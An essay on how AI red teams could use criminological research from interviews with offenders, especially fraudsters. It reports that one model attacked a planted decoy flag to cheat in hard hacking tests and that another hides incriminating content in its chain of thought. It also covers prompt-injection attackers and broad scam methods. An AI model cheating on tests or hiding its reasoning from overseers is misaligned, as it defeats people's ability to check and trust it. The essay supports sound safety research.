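# What AI red teaming can learn from research that interviews offenders

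## AI red teaming and the study of crime through offenders' accounts

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its failures before real adversaries do. The practice came to artificial intelligence from the military and computer security. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it mostly involves people or other models writing prompts to elicit behaviour the developer wants to prevent. Criminologists use a much older method to learn how adversaries work. For about a century, they have interviewed burglars, robbers, thieves and fraudsters about how they choose targets and carry out crimes, and for just as long they have argued over how much of the answers to believe. An AI developer worried about fraud might reasonably want its red team to use some of that knowledge, and perhaps to include some of the people who have it.

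### Misuse and alignment

A misuse red team tests whether people could use a model to cause harm. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes such a test, run in September 2026 by Scale AI, a contractor that tests models for their developers. The company gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks. Another language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

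An alignment red team tests whether the model itself deceives, manipulates or breaks rules against its developers' or users' wishes, so the test doesn't need a malicious user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives an example. OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises, in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag, and planted a second flag as a decoy in the equipment around the exercise. Going after the decoy would be cheating. At its highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns against reading much into the zero, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

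A former fraudster on a misuse red team would do roughly what they used to do, but with a model's help. On an alignment red team, they would instead have to recognize conduct they know from their own past in a model's output.

### Whom red teams recruit

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses outside testers. It lists individuals with expertise in adversarial testing or a relevant subject, academic groups that study how models fail under attack, and firms that specialise in red teaming. OpenAI chooses priority subjects for each model, such as natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own for GPT-4, and disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The paper also names attributes on which a team's makeup might vary, such as education, age, gender, location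 and languages, but does not include experience of crime. When OpenAI advertised its red teaming network in 2023, it asked for "lived experiences" alongside subject knowledge, which could include having committed fraud.

By 2026 specialist organisations played a prominent part in testing new models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used Gray Swan, which tests resistance to adversarial attacks; SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks; and Irregular, a security laboratory. It also held a two-day workshop on biological threats with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. The model's system card includes fraud among the harmful requests that the model must handle safely when it acts as an agent, but OpenAI based those tests on difficult conversations from real use of its products.

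Governments recruit in much the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute used a team with expertise in both AI red teaming and biosecurity to examine OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI. The company said it gave the team versions of its models with some guardrails removed.

Anthropic recruited more widely for one exercise, inviting 405 people, mostly through an announcement on its public website, to attack a set of filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), applicants described their experience of jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. Screening for ethics is sensible when people will be attacking a safety system, but depending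 on what the questions ask, it could also exclude applicants who are frank about a history of fraud.

Google discloses less about who red teams its Gemini app. It says that trust and safety teams and "external raters" do the work, but the AI Agent Index, a public register of AI agents, notes that it doesn't name the outside parties. Among contractors, Scale AI uses people with offensive-security skills. SecurityWeek profiles someone with that background, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike who came to AI red teaming from penetration testing, which involves breaking into clients' systems with their permission.

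Interviews with red teamers give a similar picture. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries, all with a background in computer science and 15 of them doctoral students. The sample is heavily academic because only three of the 16 industry practitioners whom the researchers invited agreed to take part. The 15 participants in *Organization Matters* (2025) were more mixed: six worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for independent red teaming firms and two on government projects. One was an expert on risk and crisis management. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports, based on earlier research, that most in-house red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

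Searches of the web and the news in late 2026 found no red team that had recruited former fraudsters, or other former offenders, for what they learned by offending. Some may have done so, since companies rarely publish their testers' histories, and a pool of 405 testers may well include a former offender. But nobody appears to have described doing it deliberately, so there is no track record to judge, and the case for or against it has to rest on evidence from elsewhere.

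*Red teaming* (2025), a blog post by Mindrift, a company that supplies people for AI training, quotes a quality reviewer called Nicole who asked contributors to write as malicious users would. "People really struggled with it," Nicole says, partly because it felt wrong. One reviewer's impression on a company blog is thin evidence of a gap in red teaming, but a former offender might not have the same difficulty.

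Human red teamers of every background now compete with automated ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the target model will read while it works. In a replica of an earlier contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers. However, the contest measured skill at tricking software, not the skill at tricking people that fraudsters have.

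Laboratories can learn about that skill from their own records. OpenAI publishes reports on scam operations that have used its models, and it has drawn from them a simple outline of how a scam runs. Scammers message many people, excite or frighten those who reply, and then extract money or information. Such records are valuable because they show real conduct. But researchers have to ask scammers which approaches they considered and dropped, why one victim looked more promising than another, and what happened by telephone, because the records don't include these details.

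### A century of asking

An offender account is what a person who has committed crimes says about how and why they did so. Sociologists in Chicago made such accounts a standard source in the 1920s and 1930s. The best known is Clifford Shaw's *The Jack-Roller* (1930), the first-person life story of Stanley, a young man who robbed drunks. Bernasco explains in *Learning about crime from criminals* that Shaw and his colleagues based their life histories not only on interviews with the boys but also on interviews with people who knew them, police records and newspaper stories.

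Even so, doubts about such accounts arose at once. In his preface to Shaw's next book, in 1931, the sociologist Ernest Burgess asked whether the writer of a life history was telling the truth, whether he was shaping the story for an imagined audience, and whether anyone knows the causes of their own behaviour well enough for even a sincere statement to be fully believed. He proposed checking the story with family, gang associates, teachers and probation officers, and against official records. Shaw was less worried, and held that even fabrications had value if the researcher recognised them as fabrications.

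Edwin Sutherland's *The Professional Thief* (1937) dealt more closely with fraud. Its narrator, called Chic Conwell in the book, was a career thief who knew the confidence trades from experience. He described stealing as an occupation with its own skills, training and code of conduct. Sutherland edited and annotated the account.

Later researchers sought out active offenders, meaning people at liberty and still committing crimes. In St Louis, Missouri, the criminologists Richard Wright and Scott Decker used contacts on the street to find and interview 105 residential burglars for *Burglars on the Job* (1994) and 86 armed robbers for *Armed Robbers in Action* (1997). Topalli, Dickinson and Jacques argue in *Learning from Criminals* (2020) that active offenders' memories are rich, detailed and accurate because their crimes are current, but other criminologists defend interviews in prison.

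Interviews with offenders can reveal events that never enter police records. *Using Offender Interviews to Inform Police Problem Solving* (2005), a guide for police forces from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes active armed robbers who told interviewers about many crimes against themselves that they had not reported. Often these crimes were retaliation for their own earlier robberies, and some led to further rounds of violence. A police analyst working from reported crime would have missed this sequence.

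Researchers have since used the method to study online crime. Heith Copes and Lynne Vieraitis interviewed 59 identity thieves in United States federal prisons. Joshua Aransiola and Suraj Asindemade spoke to "Yahoo boys", young Nigerians who make a living from internet fraud, and Alice Hutchings interviewed hackers and online fraudsters in Australia. For a red team concerned with scams, this work is more relevant than the research on burglary, but there is much less of it. Bernasco observes that within criminology, police data and victim surveys have multiplied over recent decades, while research with offenders has not grown comparably.

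### Consistent answers, true answers and unspoken skill

All the arguments about these interviews involve two terms from research methods, reliability and validity. An account is reliable if the person gives the same answer each time, and valid if the answer is true. If a former fraudster says in three separate interviews that he only ever took money from the rich, his answer is reliable, but it may not be valid, because it could be a false story he has told himself for years.

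Two studies that Bernasco summarises checked offenders' accounts in different ways. Carlo Morselli and Pierre Tremblay asked prisoners in Canada how much they had earned from crime before their sentences, then tested in several ways whether the figures were consistent with one another. Such tests catch confused answers and careless invention, but a well-rehearsed lie would pass. Birgit Zetinigg and Matthias Gaderer interviewed imprisoned bank robbers, compared their accounts with official files and newspaper reports, and visited the banks to talk to managers and clerks who had witnessed the robberies. Only this kind of comparison, with sources that do not depend on the robber, directly tests whether an account is true.

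Red teams could easily mistake a consistent account for an accurate one, because repetition is strong evidence in their own work. A jailbreak that succeeds every time is a solid finding. But when a former fraudster insists every time that a certain opening line works on widowers, he shows only that he believes it or wants the team to believe it.

Interviews miss some of what offenders know because it is tacit. Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Many criminologists treat offenders as experts in offending, and Bernasco points out that experts rely on automated routines and judgments. A burglar may see at a glance that a house is empty and then struggle to list the cues. A telephone fraudster may hear doubt in a voice and change approach before thinking about it. Even an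 entirely honest interviewee can therefore leave out the most useful part, and interviewees who are pressed for reasons may make them up on the spot.

### From burglars to AI

Criminology and AI red teaming both study conduct that people hide, so the cases that surface are a skewed sample. Police files cover the offenders who were caught, and an AI lab's abuse reports cover the scammers it noticed. Both fields try to correct for this by taking the adversary's point of view, but criminologists interview actual offenders, while red teams mostly ask engineers to imagine being adversaries.

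AI red teaming and offender research also share the problem that testimony can be unreliable. Alignment researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control this text better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Burgess worried that a writer's idea of his audience affects his account, and a similar worry applies to a model's chain of thought.

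The findings transfer less well than the methods. Much of the strongest evidence concerns burglary, where the target is a house that stays in place and does not respond. A fraudster, by contrast, talks with the victim and chooses each move based on the victim's replies. White-collar offenders are also often willing to talk about how they did it because they do not see it as wrong, a point that Bernasco takes from research on their autobiographies. Even the wording of questions may therefore need to change between a burglar and a fraudster.

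AI changes how fraud works. A scammer has limited time, and presumably chooses victims carefully in part to avoid wasting it. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* explains that chatbots loosen this limit because they can write endless variations of a deception at little cost. For that investigation, the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding helped test how older Americans responded to nine chatbot-written phishing emails, messages that lure the reader into clicking a harmful link. Chatbots may also be more persuasive than people. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reports on a simulated romance scam in which bots got people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for humans. If that result holds outside the simulation, former fraudsters' accounts of what works on victims will describe a weaker adversary than the one red teams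 now have to imitate.

Models also change faster than houses. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowledge of how to get past a particular model therefore goes out of date quickly. A fraudster's knowledge of lonely or frightened people should stay useful for longer, which is a reason to value former fraudsters more for judging what a model produces than for getting past its refusals.

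The gap between AI red teaming and research on offenders is widest for alignment. Burglars talk about money, opportunity and the fear of arrest, and nothing in their accounts explains why GPT-5.6 Sol pursued a planted flag in more than half of the hardest cases when its successor did not. OpenAI treats that as a question about training, specifically whether penalties for cheating on some tasks carry over to others. A person who once manipulated people for a living might still recognise manipulation in a model's replies, but no study of burglars can show whether they would.

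## Which questions offenders can answer

Burglars have given researchers useful accounts of how they choose a house, and other evidence has largely confirmed them, but embezzlers' explanations of why they stole have been disputed for seventy years. A red team that brings in a former fraudster will have limited time with that person, so it helps to know which kinds of question past interviewees could answer. None of the interviews described here dealt with AI, so any lessons for red teaming are extrapolated from other crimes.

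### Five uses for an offender's answers

*Learning from the Offenders' Perspective on Crime Prevention* (Jacques and Bonomo, 2016) lists five ways in which research with offenders can help prevent crime. Its focus is situational crime prevention, which changes the setting rather than the offender's character, so that a crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. An AI developer that adds a filter to its model does much the same thing, so the list applies fairly well to AI.

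The most obvious use of offender interviews is to ask whether a particular defence works. Jacques and Bonomo give the example of a study by Leclerc, Wortley and Smallbone of adults who had sexually abused children. By the offenders' account, more than half of the children who said no, or said they did not want the contact, avoided it. Fighting back worked in 11.8% of cases and yelling for help in 4%. Those offenders were asked about events that had happened, whereas a scammer who retired before chatbots existed could only guess whether a model's refusal would have stopped them.

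Offenders can also help without having any opinion about prevention. Copes and Cherbonneau learned from car thieves how they got keys, then worked out the advice for owners themselves. An alarm isn't enough if the thief has the key. A spare key is safer in the house than hidden in the car, and safer still in a room that thieves seldom search, such as a basement or a child's bedroom. Asking former offenders about their methods in this way is probably the most promising use for a red team, because they don't need to know anything about AI.

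A third use of interviews is to explain a result that researchers already have. Weisburd and colleagues measured what happened when police stepped up patrols in two areas with a lot of street crime. Offending fell both there and in neighbouring areas, so it hadn't just moved nearby. Interviews showed that some offenders had carried on in the same areas but had started arranging meetings by phone or beeper, quizzing clients to make sure they weren't police, and disguising their looks. These methods took time and attracted fewer customers, which may explain part of the fall. When an AI company's abuse reports drop after it adds a safeguard, the drop is harder to explain, because the scammers may have left or may just have learned to look ordinary.

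The fourth use is finding out how offenders get around a defence, for example by looking ordinary. A Chicago drug dealer told the researcher St. Jean that he worked near corner stores, fast-food places and bus stops because anyone might have a reason to stand there. Police couldn't tell from his presence alone that he was selling. A former fraudster should likewise know which pretexts sound like everyday business, and a red team can try those pretexts on a model.

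Finally, offenders can reveal harm that a defence causes by accident. Duneier spent time with unlicensed street vendors. The police confiscated any goods the vendors left unattended. The vendors couldn't take their goods to a toilet, so they urinated in the street. An AI safeguard would fail in a comparable way if it drove scammers from a monitored chatbot to a model they could download and run in private. Someone who had been subject to such safeguards might predict this.

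Jacques and Bonomo think that quantitative research is often better for finding out whether a defence works, while open-ended interviews are better for learning why it works, how people evade it and what else it does. A red team with two or three former fraudsters can measure for itself how often a model refuses, so it should ask them what a scammer would try next, which it can't measure.

### What burglars look for

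Research on burglary has the best record. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) reviews several decades of it, including the St Louis interviews and a study in Texas. Experienced burglars first check the lights, windows and blinds for signs that nobody is home. They want side or rear access, which gives them a way in and out, and they want cover, which is better when a house stands apart from its neighbours. They use the décor and the cars to estimate how much they are likely to gain. In the 1980s, Bennett and Wright showed burglars photographs and videos of houses, and the burglars mentioned cues of this kind without prompting.

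Burglars tend to give little weight to locks and alarms, because they expect the residents to have been careless somewhere. A homeowner or a police officer asked to imagine being a burglar might well have started with the locks. Once inside, burglars look for things that are valuable, easy to carry and hard to identify.

Other researchers have checked burglars' accounts by comparing houses that burglars entered with houses that they left alone. If burglars prefer a concealed house with easy access at the back, the burgled houses should have those features more often. Nee and colleagues report that numerous comparisons support the burglars' description of an ideal target, and they highlight one by Langton and Steenbeek that used Google Street View images. Such comparisons show that the cues burglars describe are associated with burglary even in places where nobody interviewed them, though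 they can't show that a particular burglar noticed a particular hedge.

Fraud researchers have no comparison group like the unburgled houses on a street. They can find the victims who complain, but they can't observe the people a scammer called and gave up on. Chat logs would be the closest substitute, since they include the failed conversations. Until someone uses them to compare victims with people who weren't defrauded, a fraudster's list of promising victims deserves less confidence than a burglar's list of promising houses.

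Interviewers can also miss an offender's other crimes by taking labels too literally. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the burglars in three American studies also committed robberies, sold drugs and stole cars, and specialists are rare. Nee and colleagues see somewhat more specialisation, particularly among property offenders as they get older. Either way, a red team that hires someone for their experience as a romance scammer should ask what other crimes they committed, because the label may reflect only the case that went to court.

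### How fraudsters describe the work

Fraudsters have given good descriptions of their methods since at least the 1950s, though the descriptions can be disappointingly ordinary. *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (Cressey, 1952) reports on long, repeated interviews with about 125 prisoners in Illinois, California and Indiana who had accepted a position of financial trust in good faith and then abused it. Cressey wanted to know whether they had learned to do it from other criminals, as the leading theory of the time predicted, and found that they had instead used the skills of their normal jobs, mostly to hide the theft afterwards. One accountant said he had learned what he needed from advanced courses in how to detect and prevent embezzlement.

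All but one of Cressey's interviewees said that anyone in their position could have done the same thing just as easily. The exception claimed to have invented his system, but Cressey doubted this because people in similar jobs were using it all over the United States. This implies that an embezzler's request to a chatbot may look like a request for help with bookkeeping. A red team that tests only obviously criminal requests would miss it.

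Telephone fraud involves more specialised work, which Shover and Coffey (2002) got people to describe in detail for *The Origins, Pursuits and Careers of Telemarketing Predators*. They collected the names of 308 convicted telemarketers from newspapers and websites, traced those in prison through the Federal Bureau of Prisons, and later added people on probation. They interviewed 47 people (22 owners, eight managers and 17 sales agents), who had spent an average of just over eight years in telemarketing.

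A larger firm generally bought a "lead list", or "mooch list", of people who had money to spend or had responded to promotions before. Sales agents called them, using scripts with replies to whatever the person might say, and weeded out the cautious and the uninterested. They passed promising contacts to a "closer", a more experienced and better-paid agent. The best closers, called "reloaders", kept in touch with people who had already paid and persuaded them to pay again. One interviewee said he had no interest in a customer who bought once or twice, and wanted to sell to the same people ten times.

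Most of these details concern work that a chatbot could plausibly do. They also suggest that asking a model for an opening pitch tests a small and perhaps unimportant part of the operation. The replies to hesitation and the long, friendly contact with a past victim look more important.

One telemarketer said that local police raided his firm and took everything except the database of leads, which he compared to leaving a pile of drugs in the corner for an addict. He was explaining why he hadn't stopped, but his story also suggests that the leads were what the firm needed to start again. A red team could ask any former fraudster what would have been hardest to replace.

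*Identity Theft* (Copes and Vieraitis, 2007) gives another reason to ask offenders about supplies. The identity thieves interviewed for it most often got personal information by buying it from employees of the businesses and government agencies that held it. A red team working from imagination would probably have started with a deceptive email. Sources of stolen data have surely changed since 2007, so this answer may be out of date, but it is still useful to ask offenders where they got the information.

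Aransiola and Asindemade's interviews with Nigerian "Yahoo boys" are closer to online romance scams than research on embezzlement or telephone sales is. But fraudsters know only what they tried and whether the money arrived, and even frank ones rarely know which part of the attempt made the difference. A fraudster who says he used a magic charm to win a victim's trust may be truthfully reporting what he did, but his report is no evidence that the charm had any effect. The same is true of a favourite script or a theory about lonely people.

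People who had committed fraud internationally helped to write Harding, Cooper and colleagues' *The Liminality of Fraud* (2024), which uses romance fraud and invoice fraud as its main cases. It points out that fraudsters don't always want money straight away. Personal data may be worth more, since a fraudster can use it to take out loans in the victim's name, and may also use the victim to reach an employer. A red team that scores a model's conversation as harmless because nobody asked for money could therefore miss the most profitable part of the fraud.

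### The fraud triangle and its critics

The best-known theory of fraud also comes from interviews, and its history is a reason for caution when asking people why they did something. Cressey concluded that trusted people steal when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share, see that their position offers a secret way to solve it, and find words that let them go on thinking of themselves as honest. They often called it "borrowing". Later writers on auditing turned this into the "fraud triangle", a term Cressey never used, whose corners are pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

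The triangle became a rule that all three conditions must be present when fraud occurs, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants repeated in its 2002 auditing standard. Textbooks compared the conditions to the heat, fuel and oxygen of a fire, which goes out if any one is removed. Cressey had written that rationalisations were always present before the crime.

Schuchter and Levi (2015) examined whether this was true in *Beyond the Fraud Triangle*, using interviews with offenders. In 2010 Schuchter interviewed 13 people convicted of business fraud, nine in Switzerland and four in Austria. All were senior, including chief executives and politicians, and together they had caused direct losses of several hundred million Swiss francs or euros. None was in prison at the time, and most of the interviews took place in a café.

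Most of the interviewees blamed pressure, the trigger they mentioned most often, but several said there had been no pressure, no incentive and nothing to rationalise, because they hadn't thought they were doing anything wrong. By their own account, none of the group rationalised the fraud. Some described an inner voice that told them not to do it and grew quieter as time passed and nobody noticed. Schuchter and Levi concluded that opportunity is the only necessary condition for fraud, though they admit this may be a tautology, since nobody can commit a fraud without the opportunity to do so.

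Thirteen interviews are enough to refute a claim about every fraudster if at least one of them provides a true counterexample. It is hard to tell whether one does. An executive who says "We never decided to deceive the people" may be describing an honest mistake, or may be giving what Cressey called a rationalisation. Schuchter and Levi note that complaints about weak controls and high pressure could also count as rationalisations, though they mostly chose not to read them that way. They also point out that convicted executives have reputations to rebuild and something to gain from showing remorse, so their reports of an inner voice are open to doubt too.

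A second test found almost the opposite of the first, in which the executives in the café stressed pressure and offered no excuses. *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) repeated Cressey's study with 25 men in American federal prisons who had committed crimes through their jobs. It found strong evidence of rationalisation but weak support for the secret financial problem, which about half of the men did not mention.

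Schuchter and Levi suggest that the setting may matter, since people interviewed in prison may feel more like convicts and have a greater need to justify themselves. That would fit the difference on rationalisation. But the two groups also differed in country and probably in rank, and the researchers analysed the interviews differently, so the setting is only one possible explanation.

Cressey's claim was about what goes through a person's mind before the crime, but interviewers can only ask about it afterwards. Schuchter and Levi cite an experiment by Murphy in which accounting students who chose to misreport rationalised it easily afterwards, even though they didn't have to explain themselves to anyone. An excuse given in an interview could therefore have formed before the crime or after it.

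The fraud triangle has a simpler limitation that matters more to a red team. Harding and colleagues object that it covers only insiders, people who start out honest and later commit fraud. Cressey defined his subject that way, so he could hardly have found anything else. A romance scammer who creates a false profile to steal has never held a position of trust in good faith. The triangle might help red teamers simulate an employee who asks a chatbot to help cover a shortfall, but it is unsuitable for simulating a scammer.

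### What the interviews left open

Interviews can't show how common an offence is. Jacques and Bonomo explain that there is no list of all offenders, and that a researcher who finds interviewees through acquaintances can't treat them as a random sample. Prison records do provide a list, but only of people who got caught. Shover and Coffey relied on the American Association of Retired Persons, not their own 47 interviews, for a figure on how much telemarketing was fraudulent. The association estimated that up to 10% of the 140,000 firms operating in 1996 were fraudulent. A former scammer who tells a red team that "everyone uses AI now" is describing their own acquaintances, so the team shouldn't base its priorities on that claim.

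Offenders do answer questions about their motives, often fluently. Nearly all the fraudulent telemarketers said they did it for the money, and most reported earning between $100,000 and $250,000 a year, so there is no reason to doubt that money mattered. But one said that it soon became about power instead: "I can make people do what I wanted them to do." In *Dialing for Dollars*, Shover, Coffey and Sanders (2004) offer an explanation that the telemarketers didn't give. They argue that people with unremarkable preparation for conventional careers were drawn to work that paid well and required few credentials, and stayed partly because they had learned to talk about it in ways that deflected blame. All of these explanations may be true, but an interview offers no obvious way to decide how much each factor contributed.

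Cressey ran into a similar problem when he asked the prisoners he interviewed, in at least four different ways, where they had picked up the idea that what they did was acceptable. In at least 80% of cases, neither they nor he could identify a source. Unwillingness to talk is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the prisoners were cooperative and could explain exactly how they had altered the books. The question is also hard for law-abiding people, few of whom could say where they got their ideas about honesty.

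Interviewees have been no better at saying what would deter them. The telemarketers found questions about penalties hard to answer because most denied that they had been committing crimes. One thought the worst that could happen was a complaint and a refund, then added that he might go to prison for six months or a year. The National Institute of Justice's *Telemarketing Predators* (2005), a summary of the same study, describes the interviewees as undeterred by the threat of punishment but calls the deterrent effect of long sentences unclear. Both statements can be true, because anyone the penalties had deterred would not have become a convicted telemarketer and so would not have been interviewed.

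Other offenders respond to threats to some extent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that sanctions work to a limited extent in some circumstances, and it reports that arrestees in St Louis were evenly split on whether they feared punishment more than being on the street without a gun. Offenders' proposals for prevention also need to be treated with care. The executives Schuchter and Levi interviewed thought that less pressure at work would reduce fraud. They may be right, but this remedy puts much of the blame on the employer. They also said they wouldn't have accepted help from a confidential helpline at the time, which is more believable because it doesn't make them look good.

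It is better to ask offenders what made them abandon a particular attempt than to ask "What would have stopped you?" They can answer the first question from memory, but to answer the second they have to predict how they would have acted at a time when they were different people.

Offenders also know much less about what happened outside their own role. A telemarketing agent could describe the calls, and an owner could describe the lead lists and the payroll. The agents said the owners had hidden the fraud from them, and the owners blamed it on rogue agents. Either story may be true of some firms, but each also suited the person telling it. Only five of the 47 candidly admitted they had known from the start that the work was criminal. Workers from scam compounds, some of them trafficked, probably know even less about the business above them. A red team that wants to understand a whole operation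 needs to interview people from more than one part of it, and should ask each of them mainly about their own part.

### Questions for a red team

The grades below are judgments based on research into burglary and fraud, because nobody has yet published results from trying these questions on a red team. "Well" means that a cooperative former offender should know the answer, though the answer they give may not be true.

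| Question for a former offender | Answerable? | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do, step by step, from first contact to payment? | Well | Telemarketers gave detailed accounts of lists, scripts and handovers between staff. |
| What did you say when someone hesitated? | Well | Handling hesitation was routine work, and telemarketers' scripts included replies for it. Some skill may still be hard to put into words. |
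| Where did you get names and data, and what would have been hardest to replace? | Well | Identity thieves could name their suppliers. The answers go out of date, so the team should ask when this was. |
| How did you get around a check that you actually met? | Well | This is one of the uses that Jacques and Bonomo consider best suited to open-ended interviews. |
| How did you choose whom to pursue? | Partly | Burglars answered this well, and comparisons of houses supported them. Fraud lacks a similar comparison. |
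| What made you give up on a particular attempt? | Partly | The person remembers the event but may be wrong about the cause. |
| Would this model's reply have been useful to you? | Partly | They can compare it with what they used to write or say, but they may not know which of their own methods worked. |
| Could you get past this safeguard? | Partly | They can suggest pretexts for the team to try. Their prediction of success is a guess if they never faced anything like it. |
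| What did other people in the operation do? | Partly | They saw the handovers. Beyond those, agents and owners mostly blamed each other. |
| Why did you do it? | Poorly | Three studies of workplace fraudsters disagree about pressure and rationalisation, and all the answers came after the crime. |
| What punishment would have stopped you? | Poorly | Most telemarketers didn't think of their work as crime, and the people whom punishment deters aren't there to ask. |
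| How common is this kind of fraud, or the use of AI in it? | Poorly | One person's acquaintances aren't a sample of offenders. |
| Why did this model deceive its tester? | Poorly | Former offenders have no special access to a model's workings, and many struggled to explain themselves. |

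## Choosing and vetting the people to interview

Once a red team has settled its questions, it has to find people who can answer them. Criminologists have mostly interviewed either active offenders or prisoners, and they disagree about which group is better. A company can hardly employ someone who is still defrauding people, so a red team will be choosing among prisoners, former offenders and scam insiders. Scam insiders are people who have worked inside a fraud operation, including those whom traffickers forced to do it. The dispute still matters to a red team because the arguments for interviewing active offenders are mostly objections to interviewing anyone else.

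### Active offenders or prisoners

Jacques (2019), in *Which Source Possesses the Most and Highest Quality Data*, argues for interviewing active offenders by separating what people know from what they will tell an interviewer. The argument covers only what someone could have seen or heard during a crime. Like Topalli and colleagues, Jacques expects active offenders to remember their crimes more accurately than people who gave up years ago, because memory becomes distorted with time. Prisoners don't necessarily have this problem, since someone in jail may have committed a crime a few days earlier, while some studies count people as active up to a year after their last offence. Jacques objects to prisoners as a source because the police and courts don't catch offenders at random. Those in prison are likely to be less skilled, harder to deter and poorer than those who stay free, so their crimes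 aren't typical.

Offenders at liberty may also be willing to say different things from prisoners, because they have no parole board to impress. Jacques and Wright, whose argument Bernasco summarises, expect offenders who have had more law applied to them to agree to interviews more readily but to provide less information, and of lower quality. Haverkate (2020), in *On Par with the Yard*, calls prison research "a validity nightmare". Lockdowns cancel visits, and interviewers trying to build trust compete with work, meals, medical appointments, court dates and, above all, prison culture. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Concrete Advice on Conducting Offender Interviews* describes prisoners as, in a sense, the "failures". It adds that burglars who have avoided arrest work differently from those with convictions, and that interviewees saw having a routine and sticking to it as the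 key to success.

Copes and Hochstetler (2010), in *Interviewing the Incarcerated*, reply that there is no reliable evidence that active offenders give more accurate or informative interviews, and that much of what researchers know about serious offenders comes from prisons. Morselli and Tremblay (2010), in *Interviewing and Validity Issues in Self-Report Research with Incarcerated Offenders*, surveyed just over 250 prisoners in Quebec and also defend interviewing prisoners. They point out that most persistent offenders go to prison at some point, and that every prisoner was once free and active. Their respondents were not mostly failures or mostly great successes.

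This reply is good for burglary but weaker for online fraud if many persistent scammers work in countries where their victims' police can't reach them, because those scammers may never go to prison. Offenders' knowledge can also go out of date while they are in prison. The burglars whom Nee and colleagues recruited in British prisons had been inside for an average of 6.9 months, too short for their knowledge to fade much. But a fraudster eight years into a sentence has missed the whole period in which chatbots became common.

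Copes and Hochstetler proposed that researchers settle the question by using the same interview guide with prisoners and active offenders from one American state, matched on gender, age, criminal experience and type of crime. Jacques's case, made nine years later, rests on theory rather than such a test. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an anecdote in one of his notes. Active robbers would barely sit still for an hour, and one walked out after drinking two pints that Jacques had bought. A colleague could interview imprisoned robbers for hours, but most of them wouldn't discuss crimes they hadn't been caught for.

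The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports nearly the opposite, that offenders in custody are often more willing to talk about offences other than the one they are being held for. These observations could both be right, since a burglar awaiting trial has good reason to avoid discussing the current charge, while a convicted robber may not want to confess to a new crime. A prisoner's account is therefore likely to have gaps, and the team should ask which crimes the person would prefer not to discuss.

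Active and jailed burglars give similar accounts of the ordinary skills of burglary, which had become partly automatic for both groups. Nee and colleagues recount that active burglars in St Louis described "half-looking" for targets as they went about their day. *The expert mind of the burglar* (Jarrett, 2006) describes interviews with 50 jailed burglars, over three quarters of whom said that searching a house was relatively routine. So a red team can probably learn how scammers talk to victims by interviewing prisoners. It should worry more about interviewing only prisoners when it wants to know how scammers avoid detection, because the prisoners were caught.

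### What each pool leaves out

Recruiting through acquaintances reaches people who have never been caught, but the recruits know one another. Jacques spent two months failing to recruit active robbers, then happened to meet someone from an earlier study. That person recruited 28 robbers, sat in on the interviews and called out answers that were "bullshit". This help was valuable, but the sample included only robbers whom one person could persuade to come, and they may have found it awkward to contradict that person.

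Recruiting interviewees through referrals can produce a lopsided group. For *Residential Burglary*, a study in Texas, Cromwell, Olson and Avary began with three burglars referred by local criminal justice agencies and paid for further referrals until they had 30. All 30 were addicted to illegal drugs or abused them, whereas research the book cites suggested that up to two thirds of burglars were addicted or had recently used drugs. The city may have been different, but drug users who recruit their friends will tend to find more drug users. Scammers recruited this way might all come from one crew that used the same script, and a red team could easily mistake their identical answers for independent agreement.

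The main worry with former offenders is how old their experience is. Jacques notes that accepting people whose last offence was longer ago gives researchers a larger pool but more distorted memories. In fraud, even accurate memories may be out of date. Someone who stopped in 2015 might know nothing about using a model to run 50 chats at once, though what they learned about suspicious customers should still be useful.

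People forced to work in scam compounds may have seen scams run recently, but many probably know little beyond their own stage of the scam, as with the telemarketing agents. Someone who sent opening messages can help a red team judge the ones a model writes, but may never have learned how supervisors chose the victims or what happened after one paid.

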